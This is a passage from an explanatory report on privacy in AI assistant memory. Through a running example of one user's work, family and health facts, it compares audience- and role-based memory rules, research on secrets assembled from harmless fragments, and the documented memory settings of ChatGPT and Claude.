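*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a larger test on 10,000 generated histories of conversations among several people. Two versions of the system assembled a total of 200,000 model contexts without including a forbidden fact, while ordinary retrieval included at least one in 82% of its contexts. The rule also improved retrieval. The system's first five results contained 97% of the facts it needed, compared with 67% for ordinary retrieval, which used some of those places for similar facts about other people.

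That looks much better than the trade-off with similarity thresholds, but the two tests are not comparable. In Liu's histories, the rule excluded facts that the assistant was not entitled to use in the conversation, so losing them did no harm. Maya, however, is entitled to hear about her medicine at any time, and a barrier between her roles could keep that information from her when she needs it.

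### Adding a role to the label

When Maya is alone, V(C) contains only her. She belongs to every audience, so every fact passes, as the "Maya alone" column shows. The audience rule protects her from other people in the conversation, but it does not keep her own roles apart. It would not have stopped the email about her maternity leave, because she asked for that email in a private chat. Liu states that the work does not cover norms within a single audience.

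The rule below is an illustration of how a designer could extend it, and nobody has tested it. First, the application counts everyone who will read the output as a viewer, including the recipients of an email. Call this set R(C). Second, each fact has one or more permissions, and each permission pairs a role r with an audience A. A fact F may enter the model context only if it has at least one permission (r, A) for which:

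role(C) = r and R(C) ⊆ A

Both conditions have to hold for the same permission. For example, Maya could let the assistant use information about her medicine in her work planning as long as only she reads the result. That permission would not cover an email to her team.

| Fact | Permissions | Plan of client visits (workplace, only Maya reads) | Email about the visits (workplace, team reads) | Comments on her brother's business plan (family, only Maya reads) | Question about her medicine (health, only Maya reads) |
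|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers short answers | Workplace: everyone | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |
| She is pregnant | Health and family: Maya, her husband | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Her team will close | Workplace: Maya | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The client is about to become insolvent | That client's work: Maya, the two directors | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
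| Her medicine makes her drowsy | Health and workplace: Maya | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted |

Maya now gets the warning about the long drives, and the email contains nothing about her health. The assistant comments on her brother's plan without access to her client's secret. The preference for short answers that she stated while drafting emails no longer shortens a safety warning about her medicine.

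Some results are less satisfactory. Maya's pregnancy can enter a conversation about her brother's business, where it isn't needed, because that conversation counts as family. Narrower roles would prevent this, but Maya or the application would have to set more permissions. The assistant also plans her visits without allowing for her maternity leave. This protects her secret, but she has to rearrange her spring schedule herself or set a new permission for the pregnancy.

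She also asked for the plan and the email in a single request. If one model call handled both, the memory about the medicine would be in the context when the model wrote the email. The application would have to make the plan in one call and write the email in a second, which would receive the dates of the visits but not that memory.

The rule also needs a value for role(C). Software can read an email's recipients from its address line, but nothing in a private chat reliably identifies the role. Maya could select it at the start, or a model could guess it from her question. A cautious design would fail closed here too, admitting only facts with a permission for every role if the role was unclear. The assistant might then have to ask Maya which role it was serving.

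### Labels for what the assistant writes

When an assistant summarises a chat or saves a conclusion, it creates a new memory from older information. The new memory needs its own label, and Liu sets out rules for choosing one.

When a fact comes directly from a conversation, the application labels it with that conversation's audience. If the application cannot determine who was present, it does not store the fact. A language model may write the text of a memory, but it has no control over the label.

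For a memory with several sources, the application should keep the sources apart if it can, with one summary for each audience. If it can't separate them, the new memory gets the intersection of their audiences, which contains only the people who belong to all of them. A note that combined Maya's pregnancy with her client's insolvency would have this audience:

{Maya, husband} ∩ {Maya, director 1, director 2} = {Maya}

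The intersection is safe because anyone who may read the note was already allowed to see every fact in it. The union of the two audiences would have let her husband read about the insolvency and the directors read about the pregnancy. If the application has lost track of a source, it either does not create the memory or does not use it. In a small test with eight cases, intersection kept all the derived memories available, while a rule that suppressed every mixed memory left none.

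An audience can widen only through an explicit grant, which names one fact and one group of people. For instance, once Maya announces her pregnancy, she could grant her team access to that fact. Summaries do not inherit grants, because a summary might still exist after the permission it relied on has ended.

When the user deletes a fact, the application follows the same links between memories to find everything derived from it, and stops using those memories from the next answer onward. Liu did not test this part of the design. Deletion also does not erase the data from storage, and nothing can retract what a model has already written.

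These rules would affect the plan of client visits, because the assistant used its memory of Maya's medicine to make it. If the application treats the plan as a derived memory, its audience is Maya alone, as it is for the memory of her medicine. She would then have to approve the dates before the assistant could put them in an email. This is a nuisance, but the dates could reveal something, as the empty months after March did in the original plan.

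The same treatment would break the loop that Kaneko and colleagues observed, in which an assistant stores its own mention of a fact as a new memory. If the assistant warned Maya about her medicine in a work chat and saved a note of the warning, the note would have the same restrictions as the original memory about the medicine.

The drawback is that restrictions accumulate. To be safe, an application has to give the notes from a conversation the restrictions of every memory the model read, because any of those memories may have shaped the notes. Over time, fewer notes would be usable outside the conversation that produced them. The Brewer–Nash rule on writing has a similar problem.

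Role labels would make this worse. Any two audiences overlap because Maya is in both, but two sets of roles may have nothing in common. If a running summary combined her pregnancy, which belongs to health and family, with the closure of her team, which belongs to the workplace, no role could use it. An assistant with role labels would therefore need a separate summary for each role.

### Wrong labels and merged summaries

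Even if a rule follows its labels exactly, an application that mistakes one person for another will give that person the wrong memories every time. Liu tested systems with faulty evidence about identities, such as missing, conflicting or forged records. A system that ignored the faults exposed forbidden facts at 11 of 13 opportunities. One that fell back to public facts exposed none, but it withheld 15 of the 43 facts that the viewers were entitled to see. The tests were small and artificial, but they show that a cautious system may withhold many permitted facts when it can't identify who is present.

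Mistakes about roles would probably be more common than mistakes about people. An account name identifies the person, but the application has to infer the role from the conversation, which can shift from client visits to morning sickness within a sentence. The application might then store the pregnancy as a workplace fact, and the rule would allow it into every later work chat.

Some facts belong to two roles. "My brother supplies this client" is about both Maya's family and her work. Hannoon and colleagues examined the cases in which grouping memories by subject had failed. Some memories had the wrong heading, while others had a reasonable heading but were also closely connected to a second subject. A second permission would make such a fact available wherever it is useful, but each added permission also creates another place where it could leak.

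Merged summaries are harder to handle because the application can no longer check the individual facts. Liu's first system stored some memories in a knowledge graph, which links people and things by their relationships and keeps a short summary of each. A summary could mix facts from several audiences without recording where each fact came from, so Liu withheld these summaries from everyone except the owner. This protects Maya's secrets from other people, but when she is alone with the assistant, the whole summary enters the model's context, whatever role the assistant is serving.

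### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

Labelling each memory correctly cannot protect a secret that emerges only when several memories are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the code used to book it. A third session includes a public directory, which shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each piece looks harmless when the assistant stores it, but together they reveal that the user is going to counselling, where and when.

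The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 synthetic cases of this kind. In each case, the full history supports a sensitive conclusion that no single session supports and that the final task does not require. Six memory systems processed the sessions, and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the task three times with the memories that each system retrieved. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

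The model's instructions told it not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need, but it still disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases when it had the full transcripts of all the sessions, and never when it had no history. The rate was lower with memory systems than with full transcripts partly because the systems lost or failed to retrieve some of the pieces. But each system also caused disclosures in one to 15 cases where the transcripts did not.

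A memory system can combine the pieces of a secret when it writes them or when it retrieves them. In a third of the cases, the sessions allowed a system to merge the pieces into one record as it wrote them, and the six systems produced 45 disclosures. In another third, the pieces were in separate records and the danger came from retrieving them together. The systems produced 95 disclosures in those cases. A system that never merges memories can therefore still put a secret together during retrieval.

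Yang and colleagues then tried five countermeasures on two of the systems, A-Mem and MemGPT.

| Countermeasure | Disclosure, A-Mem | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Disclosure, MemGPT | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% | 11.1% → 5.9% | 18.1% → 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% | 11.1% → 0% | 18.1% → 7.0% |
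| Removing the names and codes that link records | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% | 11.1% → 1.4% | 18.1% → 20.6% |
| Retrieving only one record | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 13.2% | 11.1% → 0% | 18.1% → 16.0% |
| A second model that edits the answer | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% | 11.1% → 0.3% | 18.1% → 28.1% |

The model completed only about a fifth of the tasks even before these changes, so the figures are only a rough guide to usefulness. Removing the links between records gives the clearest evidence that they contribute to disclosure. In cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure still fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for MemGPT. But the model also refused about twice as many requests, because it sometimes needed those links for its tasks.

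The second model appears to do best on both measures, but most of its gain in completed tasks came from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. It also received a description of what each task allowed, which an everyday assistant would have to infer. Because it edits the answer only after the first model has read everything, it can remove a disclosure, but the memory may still influence the rest of the answer.

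Role labels would let the application keep memories from different roles out of the same conversation, but they would not stop people from inferring a private fact from memories that all belong to one role. For example, over several weeks, Maya might ask her assistant at work to keep one morning a month free for an appointment, to find a restaurant with good alcohol-free drinks for the team dinner, and to move a long project so that it ends before April. Each request is correctly labeled as a workplace fact. If the assistant later mentions all three in an email to her team explaining her availability, her colleagues may guess that she is pregnant, even though no memory about her health ever entered the model context. To prevent that, a filter or Maya herself would have to check the finished email.

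## Memory settings in deployed assistants

ChatGPT and Claude have no role labels like those sketched for Maya. Their users can separate memory by project, chat or account, and Claude also leaves some subjects out of its memory. A project is a folder of related chats and files, so someone with several roles could make a separate project for each. But in both products, a new project shares memory with the user's ordinary chats unless the user changes a setting or, in ChatGPT, belongs to certain organisations.

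### Separate projects

According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a project with "default memory" on a personal or Business plan can draw on conversations outside it, and outside chats can draw on the project's conversations. Such a project would organise Maya's chats without preventing information from passing between them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, conversations stay inside the project, though they can still draw on the user's saved memories.

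The alternative is project-only memory. Chats in the project can refer to one another but not to saved memories or outside conversations, and outside chats can't refer to them. Willison welcomed its launch in August 2025 in *ChatGPT release notes*, calling it the memory feature he had most wanted. Users originally had to choose it when they created a project. Since 14 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, they can also switch an existing project to it, and ChatGPT then removes the project's information from the memory it uses elsewhere. The change may take a few hours.

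Project-only memory has some limitations. Users have to set it for each project because there is no overall switch. It also requires the account's general memory to be on, so Maya could not turn off general memory and keep only project memory. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, is not available in these projects.

When a user shares a project, ChatGPT automatically switches it to project-only memory. The project doesn't use members' own memories or custom instructions, and the owner can't switch it back, even after removing everyone else. This is the closest either product comes to Liu's audience rule, because the presence of other people triggers the barrier.

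According to Anthropic, each Claude project has its own memory, which Claude combines with memory from chats outside projects. Claude can also use a project's memory in those outside chats, but not in other projects. Information may still pass between projects indirectly. If Maya had one project for a client and one for her family, Claude could mention the client's insolvency in an ordinary chat and save it again there, which could make the new memory available in the family project. Anthropic describes no rule that would prevent this. To keep a project's memory fully separate, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

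Claude's search over past chats has stricter limits. A search inside a project covers only that project's chats, and a search outside projects covers only chats that aren't in any project.

Claude used to keep a separate memory for each project. When Anthropic brought memory to paying users, Maginative's *Anthropic Brings Project-Based Memory to Paid Claude Users* described it as "compartmentalized by default". A few organisations still have that version, but everyone else now has to ask for the separation.

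### ChatGPT's health space

OpenAI has made a similar change to ChatGPT's health feature. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a dedicated space with its own memories and a one-way barrier. ChatGPT could use facts from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, in a health conversation, but it never used health information in ordinary chats. If Maya had asked about her medicine in the health space, ChatGPT could have taken her long drives into account, and her pregnancy would have stayed out of her work chats.

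On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began to replace this space for adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that, with the user's permission, ChatGPT can use connected medical records and fitness data in any chat where they are relevant. Conversations about health can also create memories for later chats, although the connected records do not create memories directly. Chats from the earlier version remain in a project that keeps the old separation. For new chats, this separation is no longer built in, so OpenAI suggests that users who want separate health memories create a project with project-only memory.

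In September, OpenAI also changed the default permission for new connections so that ChatGPT can use connected health data without asking each time. It explained that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this setting. ChatGPT makes further checks before taking an action that could disclose the data to someone else, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner, and it may ask the user to confirm. If those checks work, they would help with messages like Maya's email, but they would not stop health data from influencing a plan that only she reads.

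### One memory for chat and Cowork

Claude Cowork is a part of Claude that handles whole tasks for users, such as preparing a report or a budget. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic gave it the same memory as chat. In Anthropic's example, a user discusses a conference agenda in chat, and Cowork then has the number of guests, the city and the speakers when it works out the budget. Information from Cowork also carries over to chat.

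Three days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) pointed out that users could not keep memory on in chat but off in Cowork. Anthropic now lets them turn memory off for a single task before starting it. Cowork sessions that run on the user's computer instead of in the cloud do not use memory. The memory update did not extend to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Anthropic told a reviewer the update was about Cowork and chat.

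This matters for someone like Maya because Cowork often produces documents for other people. Since August, a remark she makes in a private chat can reach the tool that writes her reports, unless she has turned memory off or kept the remark out of memory.

### Blocking a subject everywhere

By default, Claude does not save memories about health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects, but users can turn on a setting to include them. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one, and it deletes these memories if the user turns the setting off. Even with the setting on, Claude never saves certain facts, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status. David Gewirtz of ZDNET, cited by The Next Web, thought that a warning every time might not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help.

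This default blocks a subject in every role, whereas a barrier between roles would confine it to one. The default would keep Maya's pregnancy out of the memory Claude used for her team email, but it would also prevent the warning about the drives. She would have to mention her medicine again whenever she asked about her health. If she turned on the sensitive topics setting, her pregnancy and her medicine could both enter the memory used in all her ordinary chats. To confine them, she would also have to keep her health questions in a fully separate project.

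The default also doesn't cover professional secrets. The closure of Maya's team and her client's insolvency fall outside the categories Anthropic lists as sensitive, and Claude's memory is meant to hold the user's professional context and ongoing work. Claude is therefore more likely to save the two facts that Maya has no right to share.

The default also leaves the original conversation in place. If Maya mentioned her pregnancy in an ordinary chat, that chat would stay in her history, where a later search could find it. The rules are stricter for Personal Finance, a feature that links Claude to the user's financial accounts. Once Claude has used those accounts in a chat, Anthropic intends it not to save anything from that chat or search it later. Using the accounts sets up the barrier, so the user does not have to foresee the problem.

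ChatGPT has no comparable filter by subject, and OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Users can select "Don't mention this again" beside a remembered fact, which makes ChatGPT refer to it less often but does not delete its source. Selecting this option might have reduced the remarks Del Rosario received about his divorce, but the divorce could still have influenced the advice he was given.

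### Settings for a single chat

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a chat that creates no memories and does not appear in the user's history. Before the first message, the user chooses whether ChatGPT may use existing memories, custom instructions and connected tools. If the user allows this, the barrier works in only one direction, because facts can enter the chat but not leave it. Saving the chat removes the barrier by turning it into an ordinary chat that memory can draw on.

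ChatGPT's locked chats, which arrived in October 2026, are hidden behind a PIN and have a one-way barrier. OpenAI says a locked chat can use regular memory, but new messages in it do not personalise regular chats. Locking a chat does not remove anything ChatGPT has already remembered from it. Before the release, Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) suggested that locked chats might personalise one another, which would have given users a second, private memory. OpenAI's description does not mention this feature.

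Claude has incognito chats, which are not saved to memory or found in later searches. Users can also turn memory off for a single chat and still keep it in their history. In that chat, Claude does not use or add to its memory, but a search from another chat can still find the conversation. The post *Add per-conversation memory controls for saved ChatGPT chats*, on OpenAI's community forum, asks for a similar switch in ChatGPT.

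None of these settings necessarily hides a chat from an employer. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can't open a member's memories in the settings, but the organisation's data exports include memory entries and incognito chats. If Maya asked about her pregnancy in an incognito chat on her firm's account, Claude would not remember it, but her employer could still get the text from an export.

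The table shows the main settings as OpenAI and Anthropic documented them between October and early December 2026. An organisation can restrict which settings its members may change.

| Setting | What it separates | Direction of the barrier | What still crosses | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT project, default memory | Nothing on personal and Business plans; the project's chats on Enterprise and Edu plans | None, or both ways for chats | Saved memories on all plans; other chats on personal and Business plans | On | User |
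| ChatGPT project, project-only memory | One project | Both ways | Data from connected apps | Off, except in shared projects | User, until the project is shared |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | One chat | Outward; also inward if unpersonalised | Existing memories, instructions and tools if personalised | Off | User, before the first message |
| ChatGPT locked chat | One chat | Outward | Regular memory, and anything remembered before locking | Off | User |
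| ChatGPT Health | Nothing, since July 2026 | None | Connected data, and memories from health chats | No data until the user connects it | User, or the parent of a linked teenager |
| ChatGPT, separate accounts | Everything in each account | Both ways | Data from any app linked to both accounts | One account | User |
| Claude project, account memory on | One project from other projects | Both ways between projects; none with ordinary chats | Memories to and from ordinary chats | On | User |
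| Claude project, account memory off | One project | Both ways | Nothing from memory or chat search | Off | User |
| Claude incognito chat | One chat | Outward | The organisation's data exports | Off | User, at the start |
| Claude chat with memory off | One chat | Both ways for memory | The chat itself, through later searches | Off | User, before the first message |
| Claude sensitive topics | A subject, in every role | Keeps the subject out of memory | Old chats, through searches | Subject blocked | User |
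| Claude chat and Cowork | Nothing, since August 2026 | None | All account memory, if Cowork runs in the cloud | Shared | User, one task at a time |

### Maya's facts in ChatGPT and Claude

Suppose Maya has a paid personal plan and creates four projects, one each for her family, her health, her workplace and the client in trouble. She mentions each of her five facts in the matching project. The next table shows where each assistant could later use each fact.

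| Fact, and the project where she mentions it | ChatGPT, default settings | Claude, default settings | Either product, fully separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers short answers (workplace) | Any chat | Workplace project and ordinary chats | Workplace project |
| She is pregnant (health) | Any chat | Not saved, but a search in the health project can find the chat | Health project |
| Her team will close (workplace) | Any chat | Workplace project and ordinary chats | Workplace project |
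| The client is about to become insolvent (client) | Any chat | Client project and ordinary chats | Client project |
| Her medicine makes her drowsy (health) | Any chat | Not saved, but a search in the health project can find the chat | Health project |

With ChatGPT's default settings, both the warning about the drives and the leak in the email are possible, depending on what the system retrieves and how much of it the model reveals.

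With default settings, Claude would not bring the pregnancy into the email from memory, but she would get no warning. If she asks about her brother's business plan in an ordinary chat, Claude has access to the client project's memory, which includes the insolvency, but it doesn't if she asks in the family project. She might not notice any difference between the two answers.

Fully separate projects protect the client's secret and keep Maya's pregnancy out of her work. (In Claude, she would also have to turn on sensitive topics for it to remember her pregnancy or medicine, even in the health project.) But the assistant could no longer warn her about the drives, because the workplace project has no record of the medicine. If she added the medicine to that project's instructions, the assistant would also read it whenever it wrote to her team, since neither product distinguishes a plan that only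 she reads from an email to other people.

The planned closure shows the same weakness. The closure and the email to the people who will lose their jobs both belong in the workplace project. To keep them apart, Maya would need another project for what she knows about work that her colleagues don't.

### Connected apps and separate accounts

A fact can also reach a conversation without passing through memory. ChatGPT can read connected apps such as email and calendars, even from a chat in a project with project-only memory, though OpenAI says ChatGPT may ask before an app searches outside the project. In August and September 2026, OpenAI began letting users connect several accounts to the same app, which its release notes describe as a way to bring personal and work accounts "into the same conversation". This would help Maya find a free afternoon, but an antenatal appointment in her personal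 calendar could then appear in a chat about client visits, even if her health project were kept separate.

Assistants can also send remembered facts outside the conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use details from memory to improve a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants.

Separate accounts keep more apart than projects do. Since 30 October 2026, users of ChatGPT's mobile apps have been able to stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them. Each account has its own chats, memory and settings. Two accounts could keep Maya's home life separate from her work if she didn't connect the same calendar to both, but they would not separate one client from another.

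Hank VanZile reported in September 2026 that he runs separate assistants for work and for his personal life, which share methods but not data. Maya could do the same with a checklist for planning a month of appointments, which is useful at home and at work and needs no names. She would still have to check what she copied, because a method can contain a fact. The step "leave April to June free", for example, would transfer her secret to the other assistant. VanZile's report shows that one user found the arrangement workable, but not how often facts get copied by mistake or whether other people would keep it up.

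### Choosing before speaking

Most of these settings require the user to know what a conversation will be about before it begins. Claude's switch for turning memory off locks after the first message, and so does the choice between a personalised and an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT. A project works only if the user opens the right one. But people change the subject during a conversation. Maya might start planning client visits in her workplace project and then mention her pregnancy there by asking whether she could move the early visits because of morning sickness.

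Correcting this afterwards takes several steps. She could move the chat to her health project, but the client visits would move with it. To remove a saved fact from ChatGPT, she has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, along with any copies in files or connected apps. In Claude, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it, so she has to delete those separately. In Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation also removed its information from the memory summary.

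She would also need to know that something had gone wrong. Claude shows a list of everything it remembers, organized by topic. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. ChatGPT has no list of memories for projects. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature Request*, asks the company to make project memory visible, searchable and controllable.

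The forum posts show that some users want finer control, but people who write them are probably more interested in memory settings than most. The posts don't show how many users find or understand the settings. Dash and colleagues found that users seldom ask ChatGPT to remember or forget something, which suggests indirectly that they may not plan projects around individual memories either. OpenAI's figure of 70% shows that most Health users let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time, but not whether they realised that this could include a chat about work.

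Even a careful user can find conflicting information about temporary chats. According to OpenAI's release note of 27 August, they do not use memory by default. OpenAI's page on projects says, in its section for Enterprise and Edu users, that personalisation is on by default in temporary chats. The two statements may apply to different plans, but Maya could easily read the wrong one. An older page, *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, says that temporary chats still follow custom instructions, but unpersonalised ones no longer do. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center that explains these settings in one place and links to them.

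### Documented and tested behaviour

Descriptions of these barriers come almost entirely from the companies that built them. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards for connected health data by having people try to break them, but its help page gives no results. CIMemories and PersistBench don't test whether a project-only setting keeps a memory from a model, only whether the model uses the memories it has appropriately.

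An outside researcher could test the settings without access to the companies' systems. The simplest method would be to mention an invented fact in one project, such as an allergy to a rare fruit, and then ask for recipes in another. The researcher would have to repeat the test with the projects swapped and wait several hours after changing a setting. To detect the fact's influence, the researcher could compare answers from two accounts that differed only in that fact.

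Such a test would cover only ordinary use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned off memory and personalisation.

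## What is gained and lost by keeping roles apart

ChatGPT and Claude share most of what they remember across chats unless the user asks them to keep it separate. That default saves some users a lot of effort but exposes other users' information. It also affects people who never chose the assistant, such as Maya's client.

### What separation protects

The philosopher James Rachels argued in "Why Privacy Is Important" (1975) that people need privacy to have different kinds of relationships. A man may be playful with his children and businesslike with his employees without being a hypocrite, Rachels argued, because what two people know about each other and how they behave together partly define their relationship. Santa Clara University's *Why We Care About Privacy* illustrates the idea with the difference between what people tell a spouse and what they discuss with an employer. Before Rachels,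 the sociologist Erving Goffman had used the term "audience segregation" for the way people keep those who see them in one role from seeing them in another.

Malloggi (2017) objects that Rachels may overestimate social norms, since a person's identity has several dimensions that don't follow neatly from social roles. A designer who gave Maya's assistant one memory for her role as a mother and another for her role as an accountant could run into this problem, because her friend at work belongs in both.

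Rachels's argument applies most directly to text that other people read. In a private chat, Maya isn't presenting herself to anyone. The assistant is more like someone who helps her prepare for each audience, so it may need to know a lot about all of them. It may also know things that none of those audiences know. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in that result.

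*Context Collapse* (2026), a paper on generative AI at work, describes how AI systems merge a user's different social positions. One example is a lawyer who has to keep two clients' information separate even when their documents look much alike. This would be especially difficult with a memory system that searches by similarity.

Separation can also improve advice. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. One had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, and the assistant now adds a reminder to have them loosen the cap on the water bottle, even when no caregiver is there. Another does research for clients, and an assistant recorded some of the clients' organisations as the participant's employers.

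A remembered preference can even lead a model to make choices for the user. Twenty of Cahyono's test scenarios posed questions with no single right answer, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With no stored preference, the five models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of their answers. When memory included the line about short, simple answers, they did so in 3% to 38%, depending on the model.

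Maya's employer and client have a separate claim because they have not agreed to any new use of their secrets. They can't see her memory settings and may not know that she uses an assistant.

A single profile also gives an intruder more to find. In 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private files in an unprotected cloud system (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*). Barriers between roles would do little against a leak like that if one company stored everything in the same place. Maya would have to spread her roles across separate accounts, and perhaps separate companies, to limit the damage.

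Companies have commercial reasons not to encourage keeping roles apart. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, previously on Meta's AI policy team, points out in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that language models are fairly interchangeable, so a provider can use its knowledge of a customer to stop that customer from leaving. She imagines a person who uses one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting, and asks what would keep that information out of the assistant's career advice or its negotiations with a life insurer. She also concedes that her life would be easier if AI models could see her calendar, texts and the contents of her fridge.

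Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, wants users to be able to divide their memories by purpose. For example, a user could tell the assistant to remember health conversations only when asked for health advice, and never for work. Like any barrier around a whole subject, this instruction would also have blocked the warning about Maya's medicine.

### What one memory makes possible

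The most obvious benefit of shared memory is that people don't have to repeat themselves. Seven of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed this. The researchers regard memory as an accessibility feature, not just a convenience, for people who type slowly or are tired of explaining their needs. They ask designers who would weaken memory to protect privacy to consider which users that would hurt. Some participants in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of AI assistants, were also frustrated at having to explain their situation again in every session.

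Memory systems don't always deliver this benefit. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether they help an assistant follow a user's preferences about interaction, such as how often it should reach out. With three of the systems, the assistant chose correctly about 50% of the time, no better than without memory. These systems stored what happened in earlier sessions but seldom retrieved the preferences the user stated there. Only a file-based system brought a clear improvement. Similarly, Joshi told ChatGPT several times in 2025 to ask her one question at a time, and it saved the preference but did not reliably follow it.

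A larger ambition is advice that takes account of a person's whole life. Tech Policy Press' *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "AI systems that get to know you over your life". Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) makes the fullest argument for this, based on a workshop organised with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business. The central problem it identifies is that each company has information about only a narrow part of a person's life. Someone managing a chronic illness or supporting a relative needs help that continues for years and across many tools.

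The workshop proposes one lasting memory that the user controls and can take from one tool to another. A control layer would release only what a particular task needs, log each access and let the user withdraw permission. In one example, a parent authorises a child's new clinic to see only the vaccination record. The report leaves open whether permissions should attach to a subject, a purpose, a role or a session. Stanford HAI therefore argues for storing memories together, but its limits on use could include barriers between Maya's roles.

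An assistant with shared memory can also warn the user of a danger she hasn't noticed. This matters more than saving her effort, because Maya can repeat a fact only if she realises it is relevant, and she didn't realise that her medicine was. With separate memories, she also couldn't have known that a warning was missing. It is unknown how often such warnings prevent harm in ordinary life.

Finally, people may have a right to pool their own information. One interviewee in Taheri and colleagues' study wanted the assistant to remember everything, provided nobody else could get into the account. Castro (2026), writing for a technology think tank, argues in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* that policymakers should strengthen users' control over personalisation and not constrain its development. On this view, a barrier that Maya could not lower for her own health facts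 would be hard to justify, but she would gain no right to pool her client's secrets.

It also depends on controls that work. When Bogen's team tested several assistants' memory settings, some seemed to confirm that a memory was gone but later revealed that it was still there. A reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT but could not.

### What users prefer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has the best direct test of whether people like answers based on memories about them. Participants built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and recent experiences. For each of their real questions, a model wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and another with none, and the participant chose between them. The researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

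| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory gave no clear advantage, and pushing the model to use it made the results worse. The effect also varied by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%.

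From each person's 100 questions, the researchers chose the 15 for which memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't represent everyday use. They also asked participants to leave out sensitive information, so the study tests whether personal details improve an answer, not whether people want sensitive details kept apart. Judgments were also fairly unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

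Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances. But on average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device in return for more personalized answers, or even for a subscription worth $200 a month. People may object to giving an assistant all their information at once even if they are willing to share it gradually.

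The same survey complicates the use of contextual integrity. Respondents judged scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to an outside organisation. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made the sharing more acceptable, but the purpose and the type of recipient, a hospital or a technology company, had no detectable effect. In Nissenbaum's theory, the recipient should matter a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may have objected to such sharing whoever received the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Maya would mind her own assistant using a health fact at work.

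Few researchers have asked people directly about separate memories. Six of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed discussed them. One already used different assistants for business and personal life, and would "rather correct them on the times they don't understand" than untangle information that had spread. Another was happy to start afresh every time. A third expected controls for separate memories to be overwhelming, but still wanted to make the assistant forget some personal symptoms.

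Some users make their own barriers. One user of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) had opened a new conversation to keep a personal issue out of a new task. This does not work if the assistant remembers across conversations. Several people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wrongly believed that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one chat, so they could easily rely on a new chat to keep information separate when it would not.

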